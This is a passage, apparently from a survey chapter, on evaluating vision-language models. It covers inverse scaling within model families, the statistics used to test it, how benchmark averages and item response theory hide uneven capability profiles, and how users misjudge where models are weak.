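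Errors on similar questions can need different remedies. In one example, a model placed Mukden Palace, which is in Shenyang, in Beijing because it mistook the building for the Forbidden City. In another, a model recognised a pale tussock moth but gave its native region as the east coast of North America instead of Europe and Asia. Training on more pictures of palaces might correct the first error, but more pictures of moths would not supply the fact missing in the second. The two aircraft collections also need different remedies. A better encoder could help with ordinary photographs, while aircraft seen from above mainly require training that connects their appearance with their names.

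## Differences between models of one family

Many VLM failures arise in the language model rather than the encoder, so a VLM with a larger language model should have fewer of them. Researchers can check this within a model family, a set of models released under one name in several sizes. The larger model usually does better, but in some categories it does worse than a smaller one on the same questions, a pattern known as inverse scaling. GPT-5-Mini's small lead over GPT-5 on measuring instruments may be an example, or it may be due to chance.

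When one model in a family scores clearly lower than another in one category but higher in the others, this suggests that the categories depend on partly separate skills, even though models that do well in one category tend to do well in others. If the categories all depended on one general skill, the model with more of it should do better in every category. Difficulty alone cannot explain the result, because both models answer the same questions. Models of one family also usually share an architecture and much of their training data.

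### What changes along with size

Models of one family can differ in their vision encoders and training as well as in size. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, the versions with 2 and 4 billion parameters (2B and 4B) have a 300-million-parameter encoder, while the larger ones have a 400-million-parameter encoder. The lightweight models also learned to imitate a stronger model in extra training that used only text. In InternVL3.5, another open family, the two largest models have an encoder about twenty times the size of the one in the rest.

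Even the meaning of "larger" can be unclear. In a mixture-of-experts model, a routing step selects a few parts of the network to use for each token. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion per token. The 4B model is dense, meaning it uses all its parameters for every token, so it has fewer parameters in total but more active ones.

### Counting the questions that flip

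*On the Limits of Scale* (Saxena, Suglia and colleagues, October 2026) is the broadest study of inverse scaling in VLMs. It tested 19 open models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Gemma 3 and Molmo 2 families. Each model answered 29,386 questions from eight established benchmarks. The researchers turned thinking off and asked for direct answers so that differences in reasoning length would not affect the comparison.

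They compared every pair of models within a family, using the categories that each benchmark defines. For a category with $n$ questions, let $b$ be the number that only the smaller model answered correctly and $c$ the number that only the larger one did. Then

$$\text{net} = b - c, \qquad \text{accuracy gap} = \frac{b - c}{n}$$

The largest net lead for a smaller model came from a category called Jigsaw in BLINK, a benchmark of visual perception. The model sees a picture with a missing corner and chooses which of two pieces fits. On 150 such questions, Qwen3-VL-4B scored 84% and the 30B-A3B model 60%:

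| | 30B-A3B right | 30B-A3B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **4B right** | 81 | 45 |
| **4B wrong** | 9 | 15 |

The 4B model's net lead is 45 − 9 = 36 questions, or 24 percentage points. Guessing would score 50%, so the 4B model could do the task well, while the 30B-A3B model was only modestly better than chance.

### How common the reversals are

Saxena and colleagues counted inverse scaling when a category had at least 20 questions and the smaller model had a net lead of at least five. They found 375 cases in 10,434 eligible comparisons (3.6%). The larger model had a net lead of at least five in 5,000 comparisons (47.9%).

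The rate was similar in Qwen3-VL (3.7%), InternVL3.5 (3.3%) and Gemma 3 (3.9%). Molmo 2's rate of 9.0% comes from a single pair of models. The rate varied more between benchmarks, from 14.4% of comparisons on BLINK to 1.2% on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. These rates are rough, because a net lead of five questions is 25 percentage points in a category with 20 questions but less than half a point in one with 1,109.

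In the three families with more than two models, the smallest model led the largest by at least five questions in only 9 of 666 comparisons (1.4%). Most cases of a smaller model leading a larger one reflect a dip within the range of sizes rather than a steady decline.

Thirteen categories, including Jigsaw, organic chemistry and questions about traffic scenes, produced cases in at least three of the four families. If each family's cases had fallen at random among the 222 eligible categories, about four would have. The excess suggests that some categories are especially prone to reversals. But part of it comes from the fixed threshold, since a net of five is easier to reach in categories with hundreds of questions, and several of the thirteen are that large.

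### McNemar's test and the selection problem

A net lead of five can easily arise by chance. McNemar's test, which Saxena and colleagues applied to each case, ignores the questions on which both models were right or both were wrong. If the models are equally good, each remaining question is equally likely to favour either one, like the toss of a fair coin. The probability that the smaller model wins at least $b$ of them is

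$$p = \sum_{k=b}^{b+c} \binom{b+c}{k} \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

For Jigsaw, this is the chance of at least 45 heads in 54 tosses, about one in 2.7 million. A lead of 5 to 0 gives a $p$ of 0.03, while a lead of 15 to 10, also a difference of five, gives 0.21. Both leads occur among the 375 cases.

In 133 of the cases, $p$ was below 0.05, but chance could explain these results. The researchers had picked the cases from 10,434 comparisons because the smaller model was ahead. If the two models in every comparison had been equally good, a threshold of 0.05 could have produced up to about 520 such results.

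The paper corrects for this with the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false findings to 5%. It sorts the $m$ values of $p$ from smallest to largest, finds the highest rank $k$ at which

$$p_{(k)} \le 0.05 \times \frac{k}{m}$$

and accepts every result up to that rank. The outcome depends heavily on $m$:

| | Smaller model ahead | Larger model ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Net lead of at least five | 375 | 5,000 |
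| $p$ below 0.05, uncorrected | 133 | – |
| Corrected over the 375 cases | 54 | – |
| Corrected over all 10,434 comparisons | 16 | 2,478 |

Correcting over only the 375 cases ignores how the researchers selected them, so 16 is the more trustworthy figure. Each of the other 359 cases is weak evidence on its own, but may still be real, because many categories are too small to give a clear result.

The 16 cases also overlap. According to the published counts, they involve only ten combinations of a larger model and a category. For instance, three of the cases are smaller models beating Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B by a wide margin on traffic scenes.

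Reruns give another reason to distrust small leads. The researchers reran six of the strongest BLINK cases on different hardware, with the same prompts and settings. The smaller model stayed ahead each time, but its net lead changed by up to 11 questions. On Jigsaw, the 4B model's lead over the 30B-A3B model fell from 36 to 25. More than two thirds of the 375 cases had a lead of ten questions or less, which is within that variation.

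One of the paper's examples also looks doubtful. InternVL3.5's accuracy on "Mechanics of Materials", a category of the college-level benchmark MMMU, rises to 62.1% for the 38B model, then falls to 27.6% for the 241B model. That result comes from 29 questions. The benchmark's test set has 364 questions in the same category, and no pair of InternVL3.5 models met the threshold for a case there.

### When the smaller model is only guessing

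In some of the surviving cases, the smaller model scores higher without having a skill that the larger one lacks. The task in BLINK's Multi-view Reasoning category is to identify whether the camera moved left or right between two video frames. In the reruns, Qwen3-VL's 2B and 8B models both scored 51.9%, about the same as guessing, while the 32B model scored 24.1%.

A model that is wrong three times out of four on a two-way choice has usually picked up some information about the answer. The 32B model may detect the camera's movement but report it in reverse, since objects shift across the frame in the opposite direction to the camera. If so, it perceives more than the smaller models in its family but scores lower because it consistently reverses the direction.

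The results for InternVL3.5 are similar on Forensic Detection, where the task is to find the one real photograph among four images. The 2B model scored 23.5% in a rerun, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while the 30B-A3B model scored 2.3%. Three other small models also scored at about guessing level. Together, the two categories account for six of the 16 surviving cases, so at most ten show a decline in a real skill.

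This also weakens the argument from recurrence. Multi-view Reasoning is the only category with cases in all four families. In Molmo 2, only the 4B model was right on 73 of the 133 questions and only the 8B model on 58, so they disagreed on all but two. This would happen if one model nearly always answered "left" and the other "right".

Jigsaw is better evidence of a real decline, because the smaller models scored around 80% and the drop occurred in both Qwen3-VL and Molmo 2. Gemma 3 fell even more on 41 ScienceQA questions about particle motion, from 95.1% at 12B to 51.2% at 27B.

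### What happens when models reason first

Switching thinking off makes the comparison cleaner, but it may hide an advantage of larger models. Saxena and colleagues therefore reran both models in every case with an instruction to think step by step. The smaller model kept a net lead of at least five in 96 of the 375 cases, while the larger model took a lead of that size in 101. The smaller model's lead persisted much more often on BLINK (42.1%) than on the MMMU test set (7.6%), so reasoning seems to help less when the difficulty lies in perception.

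Some of this shrinkage would probably have occurred without step-by-step prompting. The researchers selected cases in which the smaller model had a large lead, and unusually large leads tend to shrink when a test is repeated, as happened in the Jigsaw rerun. With step-by-step prompting, the larger models' accuracy rose by an average of 5.2 points and the smaller models' fell by 3.9. Selection alone could produce changes in those directions, because it favours categories in which the smaller model was lucky and the larger one unlucky.

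A counting experiment without that kind of selection points the same way. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026) reports how accurately Qwen3-VL-8B and 32B counted between 2 and 10 dots. Averaged over the nine numbers, the models scored as follows:

| | Direct answer | Listing first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 69.4% | 82.2% |

The models were close when they answered directly, and the 8B model was even ahead on three dots, by 95% to 80%. Listing lowered the smaller model's average but raised the larger one's by almost 13 points. The scores move in steps of five points, which suggests only about 20 pictures for each number of dots. Even so, a comparison based on direct answers alone would miss most of the larger model's lead on this task.

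### Reversals in Qwen3-VL's own results

Developers' reports contain similar reversals. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* gives separate scores for "instruct" models, which answer without an extended reasoning phase, and "thinking" models, which reason first. CountBench tests counting:

| | 2B | 4B | 8B | 30B-A3B | 32B | 235B-A22B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CountBench, instruct | 88.4 | 84.9 | 80.5 | 89.8 | 94.9 | 93.0 |
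| CountBench, thinking | 84.1 | 89.4 | 91.5 | 90.0 | 94.1 | 93.7 |
| BLINK, instruct | 53.8 | 65.8 | 69.1 | 67.7 | 67.3 | 70.7 |
| BLINK, thinking | 57.2 | 63.4 | 64.7 | 65.4 | 68.5 | 67.1 |

The instruct models got worse at counting from 2B to 8B, then recovered. The thinking models improved over the same range. At each size, the two versions have the same type of encoder and went through the same pretraining, so the 8B instruct model's low score must come from the later training or the way the model answers, rather than from its size or vision. The encoder cannot explain the drop from 2B to 4B, since both models use the smaller encoder.

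The 8B instruct model leads the 32B model by 1.8 points on BLINK. Saxena and colleagues cite this as an existing sign of inverse scaling, but in their own runs the 32B model scored slightly higher, 66.7% to 65.9%. Small reversals in overall scores can evidently disappear when the prompts or settings change.

On the simple-shape tasks from *Vision language models are blind*, the 32B instruct model scored 87.0 and the 235B-A22B model 80.4. The thinking versions had a similar gap, 85.1 to 79.5, so the choice of version does not explain it. The result is inverse scaling by total parameters but not by active parameters, because the 235B-A22B model has only 22 billion active parameters, fewer than the 32B model.

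### Small categories in Blind-Spots-Bench

Newer families also show reversals, but the evidence is thin. In July 2026, *Blind-Spots-Bench* (Santelmo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) released 235 questions from students in a graduate AI course, who had looked for tasks that people find easy but leading chatbots got wrong. The study tested 38 systems, with thinking switched on where available. Each model answered the questions with text outputs four times.

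In the Gemma 4 family, the 26B model did about 8% worse than the much smaller E2B model at ignoring irrelevant information. This category has only seven questions, so the difference is about two of 28 answers. All seven questions are text-only, so they don't test vision.

In the Qwen3.5 family, the 122B model did 10% to 14% worse than the 35B model on logic, arithmetic, and geometry and graphs. The 397B model scored between the two. The tasks in these categories are mostly text. Across all abstract reasoning tasks, the 35B, 122B and 397B models scored 71.1%, 62.3% and 66.7%. On tasks about objects, which mostly involve images, scores rose with model size, from 43.6% to 49.4% to 53.5%.

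One possible reason for the drop in reasoning is that the 122B model reasoned less. It wrote about 5,600 tokens per text-only question, compared with 7,300 for the 35B model. Santelmo and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### Failures that persist and failures that fade

*Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL* (Jain, Yang and colleagues, April 2026) trained a model to find other models' weaknesses. The study used three VLMs: a questioner that wrote questions about 1,000 ordinary photographs, a target that answered them, and a verifier that checked the questions and answers. Reinforcement learning rewarded the questioner for valid questions that the target got wrong. The reward was higher for questions unlike earlier ones, which discouraged the questioner from repeating one successful kind of question.

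The researchers then sorted the questions by the skills they require and compared three targets. The table shows failure rates for a selection of skills:

| Skill | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising signs | 57.5% | 49.2% | 49.9% |
| Recognising logos | 56.6% | 48.6% | 49.3% |
| Reading text | 55.0% | 41.6% | 40.6% |
| Spotting fine differences | 58.2% | 44.4% | 12.2% |
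| Judging what is next to what | 51.4% | 46.3% | 16.4% |
| Completing an image | 42.9% | 51.7% | 16.7% |

Jain and colleagues conclude that greater capacity resolves some failures and leaves others. Their comparison supports the second half of that claim better than the first. Almost all the large improvements occur between the 7B model and the 8B model, which is barely larger but belongs to a newer generation with a different encoder and training data. Between the 3B and 7B models, which belong to one family, failures at judging what is next to what fell by only 5 points, and failures at completing an image became more common.

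The questioner also adapted to each target, so the failure rates do not come from a fixed test. Qwen3-VL-8B failed 23.5% of questions about user interfaces with a 3B questioner and 50.0% with a 7B questioner. Whether a weakness seems to fade therefore depends partly on how well the questioner can find it.

### Possible causes of inverse scaling

Saxena and colleagues studied models that other groups had trained, so they could rule out some simple explanations but could not isolate a cause.

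Inverse scaling also occurs without mixture-of-experts routing. Pairs of dense models produced 193 of the 375 cases, at a rate of 3.5% of comparisons, versus 3.7% for pairs with at least one mixture-of-experts model. The difference in active parameters seems to matter more. The rate was 6.1% when the larger model had less than twice the active parameters of the smaller one, and 2.9% for the remaining pairs.

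**An unchanged encoder** could explain why a larger language model does no better on a visual task, since the language model receives much the same information, but not why accuracy falls. Such reversals made up 4.5% of comparisons between models with the same type and size of encoder and 2.3% of the others. This is consistent with some role for the encoder, but models with the same encoder also tend to be closer in size, which makes reversals more likely anyway. Gemma 3 provides the cleanest comparison because all three models share one encoder that stayed fixed during training. Its 26 reversals must therefore have arisen in the parts of the model after the encoder.

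**Stronger language priors** are a plausible cause because a larger language model has learned more about what is usually true. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* describes a round of reinforcement learning on unusual counting and clock-reading tasks, meant to remove false expectations that the models had picked up during earlier fine-tuning. Neither paper measures whether these expectations grow with model size, which researchers could test by giving every model in a family the same ordinary and altered images. Priors are unlikely to explain the Jigsaw results, because that task has no well-known answer to recall.

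**Different post-training** is the explanation with the most direct support. On CountBench, the 8B model scores 7.9 points below the 2B model in the instruct version and 7.4 points above it in the thinking version. This comparison covers only one family and one test, and it does not show which part of the later training made the difference, or whether the reasoning itself did.

To separate these causes, a developer would have to train models of several sizes with the same data, encoder and post-training, then change one of these factors at a time. Saxena and colleagues recommend such a controlled study but have not carried one out.

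## What an average score hides

A model with a higher overall score can still do worse in some categories, as the comparisons within model families showed. The overall score hides these weaknesses. It also depends on how much each category counts, which benchmark reports rarely discuss.

### One set of results, several averages

On GlotOCR Bench, the test of 158 scripts, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 95.3% on Latin and averaged 82.7% on nine mid-tier scripts and 7.7% on 148 low-tier ones. If the three tiers count equally, its average is

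$$\frac{95.3 + 82.7 + 7.7}{3} = 61.9\%$$

If the 158 scripts count equally, it is

$$\frac{95.3 + 9 \times 82.7 + 148 \times 7.7}{158} = 12.5\%$$

If every sample counts equally, it is roughly 40%, because Latin supplies 4,000 of the 16,375 samples.

All of these figures are correct, but they measure different things. Someone who picks a script at random from the list should expect 12.5%. A library where 90% of the pages are in Latin script, 9% in mid-tier scripts and 1% in the rest should expect about 93%, if its pages are as easy to read as the test images. The 61.9% figure doesn't reflect the mix of scripts that any obvious user would have. It is a compromise that keeps either Latin or the rare scripts from dominating the average.

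All of these averages have the form

$$S = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k a_k, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k = 1$$

where $a_k$ is the accuracy in category $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight. When a benchmark averages over all its questions, the weight of a category is its share of the questions. MeasureBench has more than seven times as many photographs of dials as of digital displays, so dials count that much more in its overall score, whether or not anyone intended it.

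The weights can also decide which model wins:

| Weighting | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 | GLM-OCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three tiers equal | 61.9% | 43.5% | 39.8% |
| 158 scripts equal | 12.5% | 5.1% | 2.3% |
| The library's pages | 93.3% | 76.2% | 83.2% |

Gemini leads under any weighting because it did better than the other two in every tier. PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 beats GLM-OCR under the first two weightings and loses under the third.

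A model's average score can rise while its accuracy in one category falls. Training on dials raised a small Qwen model's accuracy on MeasureBench's photographed dials by 16.5 points but lowered its accuracy on linear scales by 1.5 points. Dials make up 56% of the photographs, so the gain adds about 9 points to the overall score, while the loss subtracts at most half a point.

### Item response theory

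A plain average assumes that every question is equally informative, as Jo and Wilson (2026) point out in *Position*, a paper arguing that AI evaluations need an explicit theory of capability. Item response theory, which comes from the design of exams for people, drops this assumption. Uebayashi, Masui and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Modal Reasoning Ability and Problem Characteristics with Multimodal Item Response Theory*, apply it to VLMs. In its standard form, the probability that model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly is

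$$P_{ij} = \sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i - b_j)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the model's ability and $b_j$ is the question's difficulty. The discrimination $a_j$ sets how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability, and is not an accuracy here. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If its ability is one unit above the difficulty, the chance is 73% when $a_j$ is 1 and 95% when $a_j$ is 3. A program estimates all these values from a table of right and wrong answers, without using the content of the questions.

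Two models with the same accuracy can receive different ability estimates under item response theory. Once the discriminations $a_j$ are fixed, the estimate of $\theta_i$ depends only on the sum of $a_j$ over the questions the model got right, so a correct answer to a highly discriminating question counts for more. Item response theory therefore also weights questions, but it takes the weights from the data and gives the most weight to the questions that best agree with the overall ranking of the models.

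A version with several abilities replaces $\theta_i$ with a list of numbers and gives each question a separate discrimination for each ability:

$$P_{ij} = \sigma\big(a_{j1}\theta_{i1} + a_{j2}\theta_{i2} + \dots + a_{jD}\theta_{iD} - b_j\big)$$

Uebayashi and colleagues link a model's abilities to the inputs it receives. They distinguish a base ability, an ability with images, an ability with text, and an ability to combine the two, which applies only when the model receives both. To estimate these abilities, they gave 24 VLMs each question in four forms: complete, without the image, without the text, and without either.

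### What a single ability treats as noise

With one ability and positive discriminations, the model with the higher $\theta$ is more likely to answer every question correctly. It may still do worse on some questions by chance, but under these assumptions the weaker model cannot have a higher expected score in any category.

In GlotOCR Bench, Gemini reads Odia but not Thaana, while dots.ocr reads Thaana but not Odia. A single ability score for each system can't explain both results. If Gemini's score is higher, that can match the Odia results, but Gemini should then do at least as well as dots.ocr on Thaana, and the 69-point gap there would have to be noise. If dots.ocr's score is higher, the same problem arises on Odia. Two abilities, one for each script, would fit both results, but using a separate ability for each of the 158 scripts would only restate the capability profile.

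A theory that gives each model a single ability can still fit uneven scores if all models share the same unevenness. If every VLM reads digital displays well and dials badly, the theory can fit the scores by assigning dials a higher difficulty. A close fit is therefore no better evidence for a general skill than high correlations between categories are.

### The case for one number

One number still does a good deal of useful work. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 AI models on a common scale using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. They use the formula above with whole benchmarks in place of questions:

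$$\text{score}(m, b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

where $C_m$ is a model's capability, $D_b$ is a benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is its slope. Only about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark have a score, so many of the models never took the same tests. The common scale makes them comparable. GPT-4 from March 2023 comes out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

The fitted values account for an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores ($R^2 = 0.71$) and 81% on those with more than 40. Ho and colleagues also compared $C_m$ with a measure not used in the fit, the length of tasks a model can complete, based on how long the tasks take people. $C_m$ predicted the logarithm of that length with an $R^2$ of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for single benchmarks. This is a strong argument for combining results when someone wants to track progress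 over years or has no particular category in mind.

The 179 models differ enormously, though, so a single number seems more informative than it would for similar models. Newer models beat much older ones on almost everything, which is enough to produce a good fit. The ten most capable models were within about 0.2 units of each other, while the frontier advanced by 0.55 units a year. For choosing among those ten, $C_m$ would be of little use, and the differences between their profiles would matter more.

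Some of the errors in the fit also follow a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding test, while several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a multimodal test on which Gemini models did better than predicted. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the companies optimise for different abilities, and they accept that one number cannot describe a model fully. They mention a second analysis of nearly the same data, in which two components explain most of the variation. The first is general capability, and the second distinguishes models that are strong at coding but poor at vision and mathematics.

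Their method also weights benchmarks implicitly. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence on $C_m$ without changing any of the questions.

### Abilities that do not rise together

Joshi, Yin and colleagues (2026) got a less clear-cut result in *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations*, which covers a narrower group of models, 27 VLMs with 1 to 10 billion parameters. The team works at DatologyAI, a company that curates training data, and built its set of tests, DatBench, from 33 existing datasets to cover nine visual capabilities.

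Some capabilities rose together. The correlation was 0.90 between chart reading and general visual questions, and 0.76 between mathematics and general questions. But it was −0.29 between locating objects and understanding documents, and −0.19 between mathematics and spatial reasoning. Joshi and colleagues see a trade-off between reasoning and perception in these figures. The trade-off is uncertain, because with 26 models, a correlation of −0.29 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.1. Still, a single ability should produce clearly positive correlations between all capabilities, and the two negative pairs don't fit that pattern.

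Two of the models show how much a mean can conceal:

| Model | Mathematics and logic | Spatial reasoning | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-4B | 43.4% | 11.4% | 27.4% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 17.4% | 36.8% | 27.1% |

Of all the models, R-4B had the highest mathematics score and the lowest spatial score. Joshi and colleagues suggest that training for reasoning can damage visual skills, but R-4B and GLM-4.1V-9B differ in many other ways.

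Their comparison of "thinking" models with the standard versions is closer to a test of that idea. Relative to the standard versions, the thinking models were about 37% more accurate in mathematics, but about 54% less accurate in text reading and 48% less accurate in document understanding. Whether the average score rose or fell would therefore depend on how much weight it gave to mathematics and to documents. Answers were limited to 4,096 tokens, so some of the loss may come from long reasoning that reached the limit.

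DatBench may understate how uneven the models are. To save computing time, Joshi and colleagues favoured questions that stronger models answer correctly and weaker models miss, and gave the lowest priority to questions on which weaker models do better. They suspect that such questions reflect text shortcuts, sensitivity to the prompt or leaked test data, and some probably do. But the procedure would also give low priority to a picture puzzle that a smaller Qwen model solves and a larger one fails, and the benchmark would lose a real difference in skill.

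### What the questions in an average require

Categories usually describe a question's subject, but questions on the same subject can require very different abilities. Joshi and colleagues compared accuracy with and without the images and found that the images added 60.2 points in counting, but only 14.9 in spatial reasoning and 13.0 in mathematics. An average that weights these three capabilities equally therefore depends much less on vision than it appears to, and a better language model can raise it without any improvement in vision.

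In an October 2026 audit, *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues tested whether people could answer individual benchmark questions without the image or without the question text. They took 1,000 questions each from three widely used benchmarks, ScienceQA, MMMU and SEED-Bench. They included only questions that most annotators could answer when given the image, question text and answer options. Five people then tried each question with the image and options but no question text, and five tried it with the text and options but no image. If a majority succeeded, the researchers counted that input as sufficient.

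A question may be answerable from either the image or the text, only from the image, only from the text, or only from both together. One ScienceQA question about the capital of Wyoming includes a map with the state highlighted. People can answer it from the text or by matching the map to the list of cities. The mix of these four types differed between the three benchmarks, so equal scores on two of them do not necessarily reflect equal skill at combining images with text.

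The labels are approximate because agreement between annotators was moderate and some questions have only two options. If five people guess on a two-option question, the majority will be correct half the time, which makes the input look sufficient when it is not.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether item response theory could recover the human labels from the models' answers. The version with a single ability matched 46.2% of the labels, compared with 25% for random choice. A standard version with several abilities did no better, at 45.7%. The version from Uebayashi and colleagues, which has separate abilities for images, text and their combination, matched 55.8%, and a new method that also analyses the content of each question matched 61.3%. Adding abilities evidently helps only if they correspond to real features of the questions, and even the best method mislabelled almost four in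 ten.

### Frontier models on scientific images

The same difficulty affects comparisons between the strongest models of late 2026. Lau, Udumulla and colleagues introduced VIALS, a set of 161 tasks that use images from everyday biotechnology work, such as gels, microscope pictures and plasmid maps. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) reports results from November for models that could run code and enlarge the images. Each model tried every task three times and got credit for a task only if all three answers were correct.

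Gemini 4 Carbon came first overall with 103 tasks (64%), and GPT-6 Astra was second with 101 (63%). But Gemini 4 Carbon led in only three of the eight scientific domains, so it may not be the best choice for a laboratory that works in one of the other five.

The laboratory also could not safely pick the leader in its own domain. The benchmark averages about 20 tasks per domain, so one task is worth about 5 points, and a score near 64% has a standard error of about 11 points. Chance alone would spread the domain wins among several equally good models. The overall lead of two tasks is also too small to establish which model is better.

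The score also depends on how the three attempts at each task are combined. Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra each solved about three quarters of the tasks at least once, but when a task counted only if all three attempts succeeded, Kimi scored 45% and GPT-6 Astra 63%. A model that solves a task in 80% of independent attempts has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries, but only a 51% chance of succeeding in all three. Artificial Analysis chose the stricter rule because scientists cannot rely on an answer that changes between runs.

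### Category scores can mislead too

Replacing one average with many category scores makes each score less certain. A common way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval. For an observed accuracy $\hat p$ on $n$ questions, its two ends are

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1 - \hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. A score of 70% has an interval of 67% to 73% with 1,000 questions, 60% to 78% with 100, and 48% to 85% with 20.

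When a model has noisy scores in many categories, the lowest score usually underestimates its true accuracy in that category. For example, if a model's true accuracy is 70% in each of 20 categories, and each category has 20 questions, its lowest score will be around 51% on average, even though it has no weak category. Testing the model on new questions from the lowest-scoring category would show whether the weakness is real.

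**Answer format** can change a score more than a new model does. When Joshi and colleagues removed the answer options from AI2D, a test of science diagrams, and asked for a written answer, the average accuracy of the models they tested fell from 77.6% to 40.5%. A model can therefore score higher in a multiple-choice category than in an open-ended one even if it is equally good at both.

**Faulty questions** have the opposite effect. Joshi and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to inspect the questions that every model got wrong, and discarded 42% of all spatial questions as ambiguous, mislabelled or too low in resolution. Since every model failed these questions, removing them would raise a spatial score of 30% to 52% with no change in the model. GPT-5.2 may have rejected some valid hard questions, so the correction could be smaller.

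A model's habit of giving the same answer can make its profile look very uneven. In *Vision-Language Models Can't See the Obvious*, Dahou, Huynh and colleagues (2025) tested models from 2024 on grids of objects in which one differed from the rest in colour, size or orientation. The paper reports that Qwen2-VL-7B scored 100% on colour and size but 0% on orientation, which could be mistaken for an inability to perceive angles.

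The detailed results suggest another explanation for at least some of the zeros. In one version of the task, the prompt gave the odd object's coordinates and three solved examples. Qwen2-VL-7B was right on 34.2% of the images, with an F1 of 50.9% for colour and 0 for orientation. A model that always answers "colour" would get almost exactly these figures. If 34.2% of the images are colour cases, it finds all of them, and 34.2% of its answers are correct:

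$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.342 \times 1}{0.342 + 1} = 0.51$$

Such a model would score 100% on colour and 0% on orientation without using the image. Qwen2-VL-7B's orientation score was also not always zero. Without solved examples, its F1 was 17.7% when the prompt gave coordinates and 53.6% when a red box marked the object.

Dahou and colleagues also used photographs and concluded that models are best at colour. The odd object differs in colour in about 84% of the photographs, so a model that always answered "colour" would get an F1 of 91%, and several models scored about that. The stronger models had some real skill with colour, but it depended on how large the difference was. Qwen2-VL-72B detected every easy and medium colour difference in the grids and 60.1% of the hard ones. About 70% of the colour grids were easy, so its overall colour score was weighted towards easy differences, which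 the score alone doesn't show.

### What a good report would include

A benchmark report should give the accuracy in each category, with its confidence interval and number of questions, and name the worst category. It should also state the weights used in any overall score, so that readers with different needs can apply their own. If a category has few possible answers, the report should show how often the model gave each one, which would reveal whether it always answers "colour". A score on the same questions without the images would show how much the language model contributes.

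Jo and Wilson propose an "Evaluation Card" on which researchers document and justify the assumptions that connect their scores to a claim about capability. They do not think any one theory is best for every purpose. They also warn that the usual theories treat errors as random, while AI models often fail systematically when a question's wording or format changes. An interval based on the number of questions does not account for these systematic failures, so testing several wordings would also help.

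For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a per-script report would give 95.3% for Latin (interval 94.6% to 95.9%) and 59% for Arabic (54% to 64%). 130 scripts would tie for the lowest score, at zero, so the minimum would be less useful than the number of scripts the model reads at least half the time, which is 22 out of 158.

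## Whether weak categories can be foreseen

A per-script report like the one for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite lets a user give Latin pages to the model and Thaana pages to a person. A user who knows only the average must either accept the errors on Thaana or give up the model. But many categories have no published score, so users often have to guess where a model is weak.

People are not good at predicting where a model will be weak. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI system's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. Morris and colleagues warn that impressive results in a few areas can lead users to overestimate a model's weakest abilities. Errors can also lead users to underestimate a model. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two studies in which people rated a system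 as less accurate after an error on an easy task than after an error on a hard one. Someone who sees a VLM misread a clock may therefore stop trusting it with printed text, which it may read very well.

### Known points and gaps

The economist Gans models the problem by placing all possible tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. An AI system has the correct answers at scattered points and estimates the answers in between. Gans assumes that correct answers drift randomly along the line, so the variance of the difference between two answers equals the distance between their tasks.

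For a task $x$ between two neighbouring known points $u$ and $v$, the expected squared error of the best estimate is

$$\sigma^2(x) = \frac{(x-u)(v-x)}{v-u}$$

The error is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them. It peaks at 0.5 in a gap of length 2 and at 2 in a gap of length 8. The average error over a gap of length $X$ is $X/6$.

Suppose that gaps of length 2 and 8 alternate. The average gap is 5, but 80% of the line lies in the long gaps, so the gap around a randomly chosen task averages 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8. An evaluation that gives every gap equal weight will therefore underestimate the error, an effect known as the inspection paradox. If the known points are scattered at random with density $\lambda$, the average gap is $1/\lambda$, but the gap around a random task averages $2/\lambda$. The mean error is then

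$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2] = \frac{1}{6} \times \frac{2}{\lambda} = \frac{1}{3\lambda}$$

Gans sets the value of using the system for a task $x$ at $1 - \sigma^2(x)/q$, where $\sigma^2(x)$ is the error on that task and $q$ is the largest error at which the answer is still worth having. A user who cannot see the error on a given task has to decide from the mean error, $1/(3\lambda)$, and should use the system only if $q$ is at least that large.

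In the example with alternating gaps, the mean error is 6.8 / 6, or 1.13. If $q$ is 1, using the system for everything loses an average of 0.13 per task. A user who could see the local error would use the same system only for the 43% of tasks where the error is below 1, and would gain 0.24 per task, averaged over all tasks.

### What more data does

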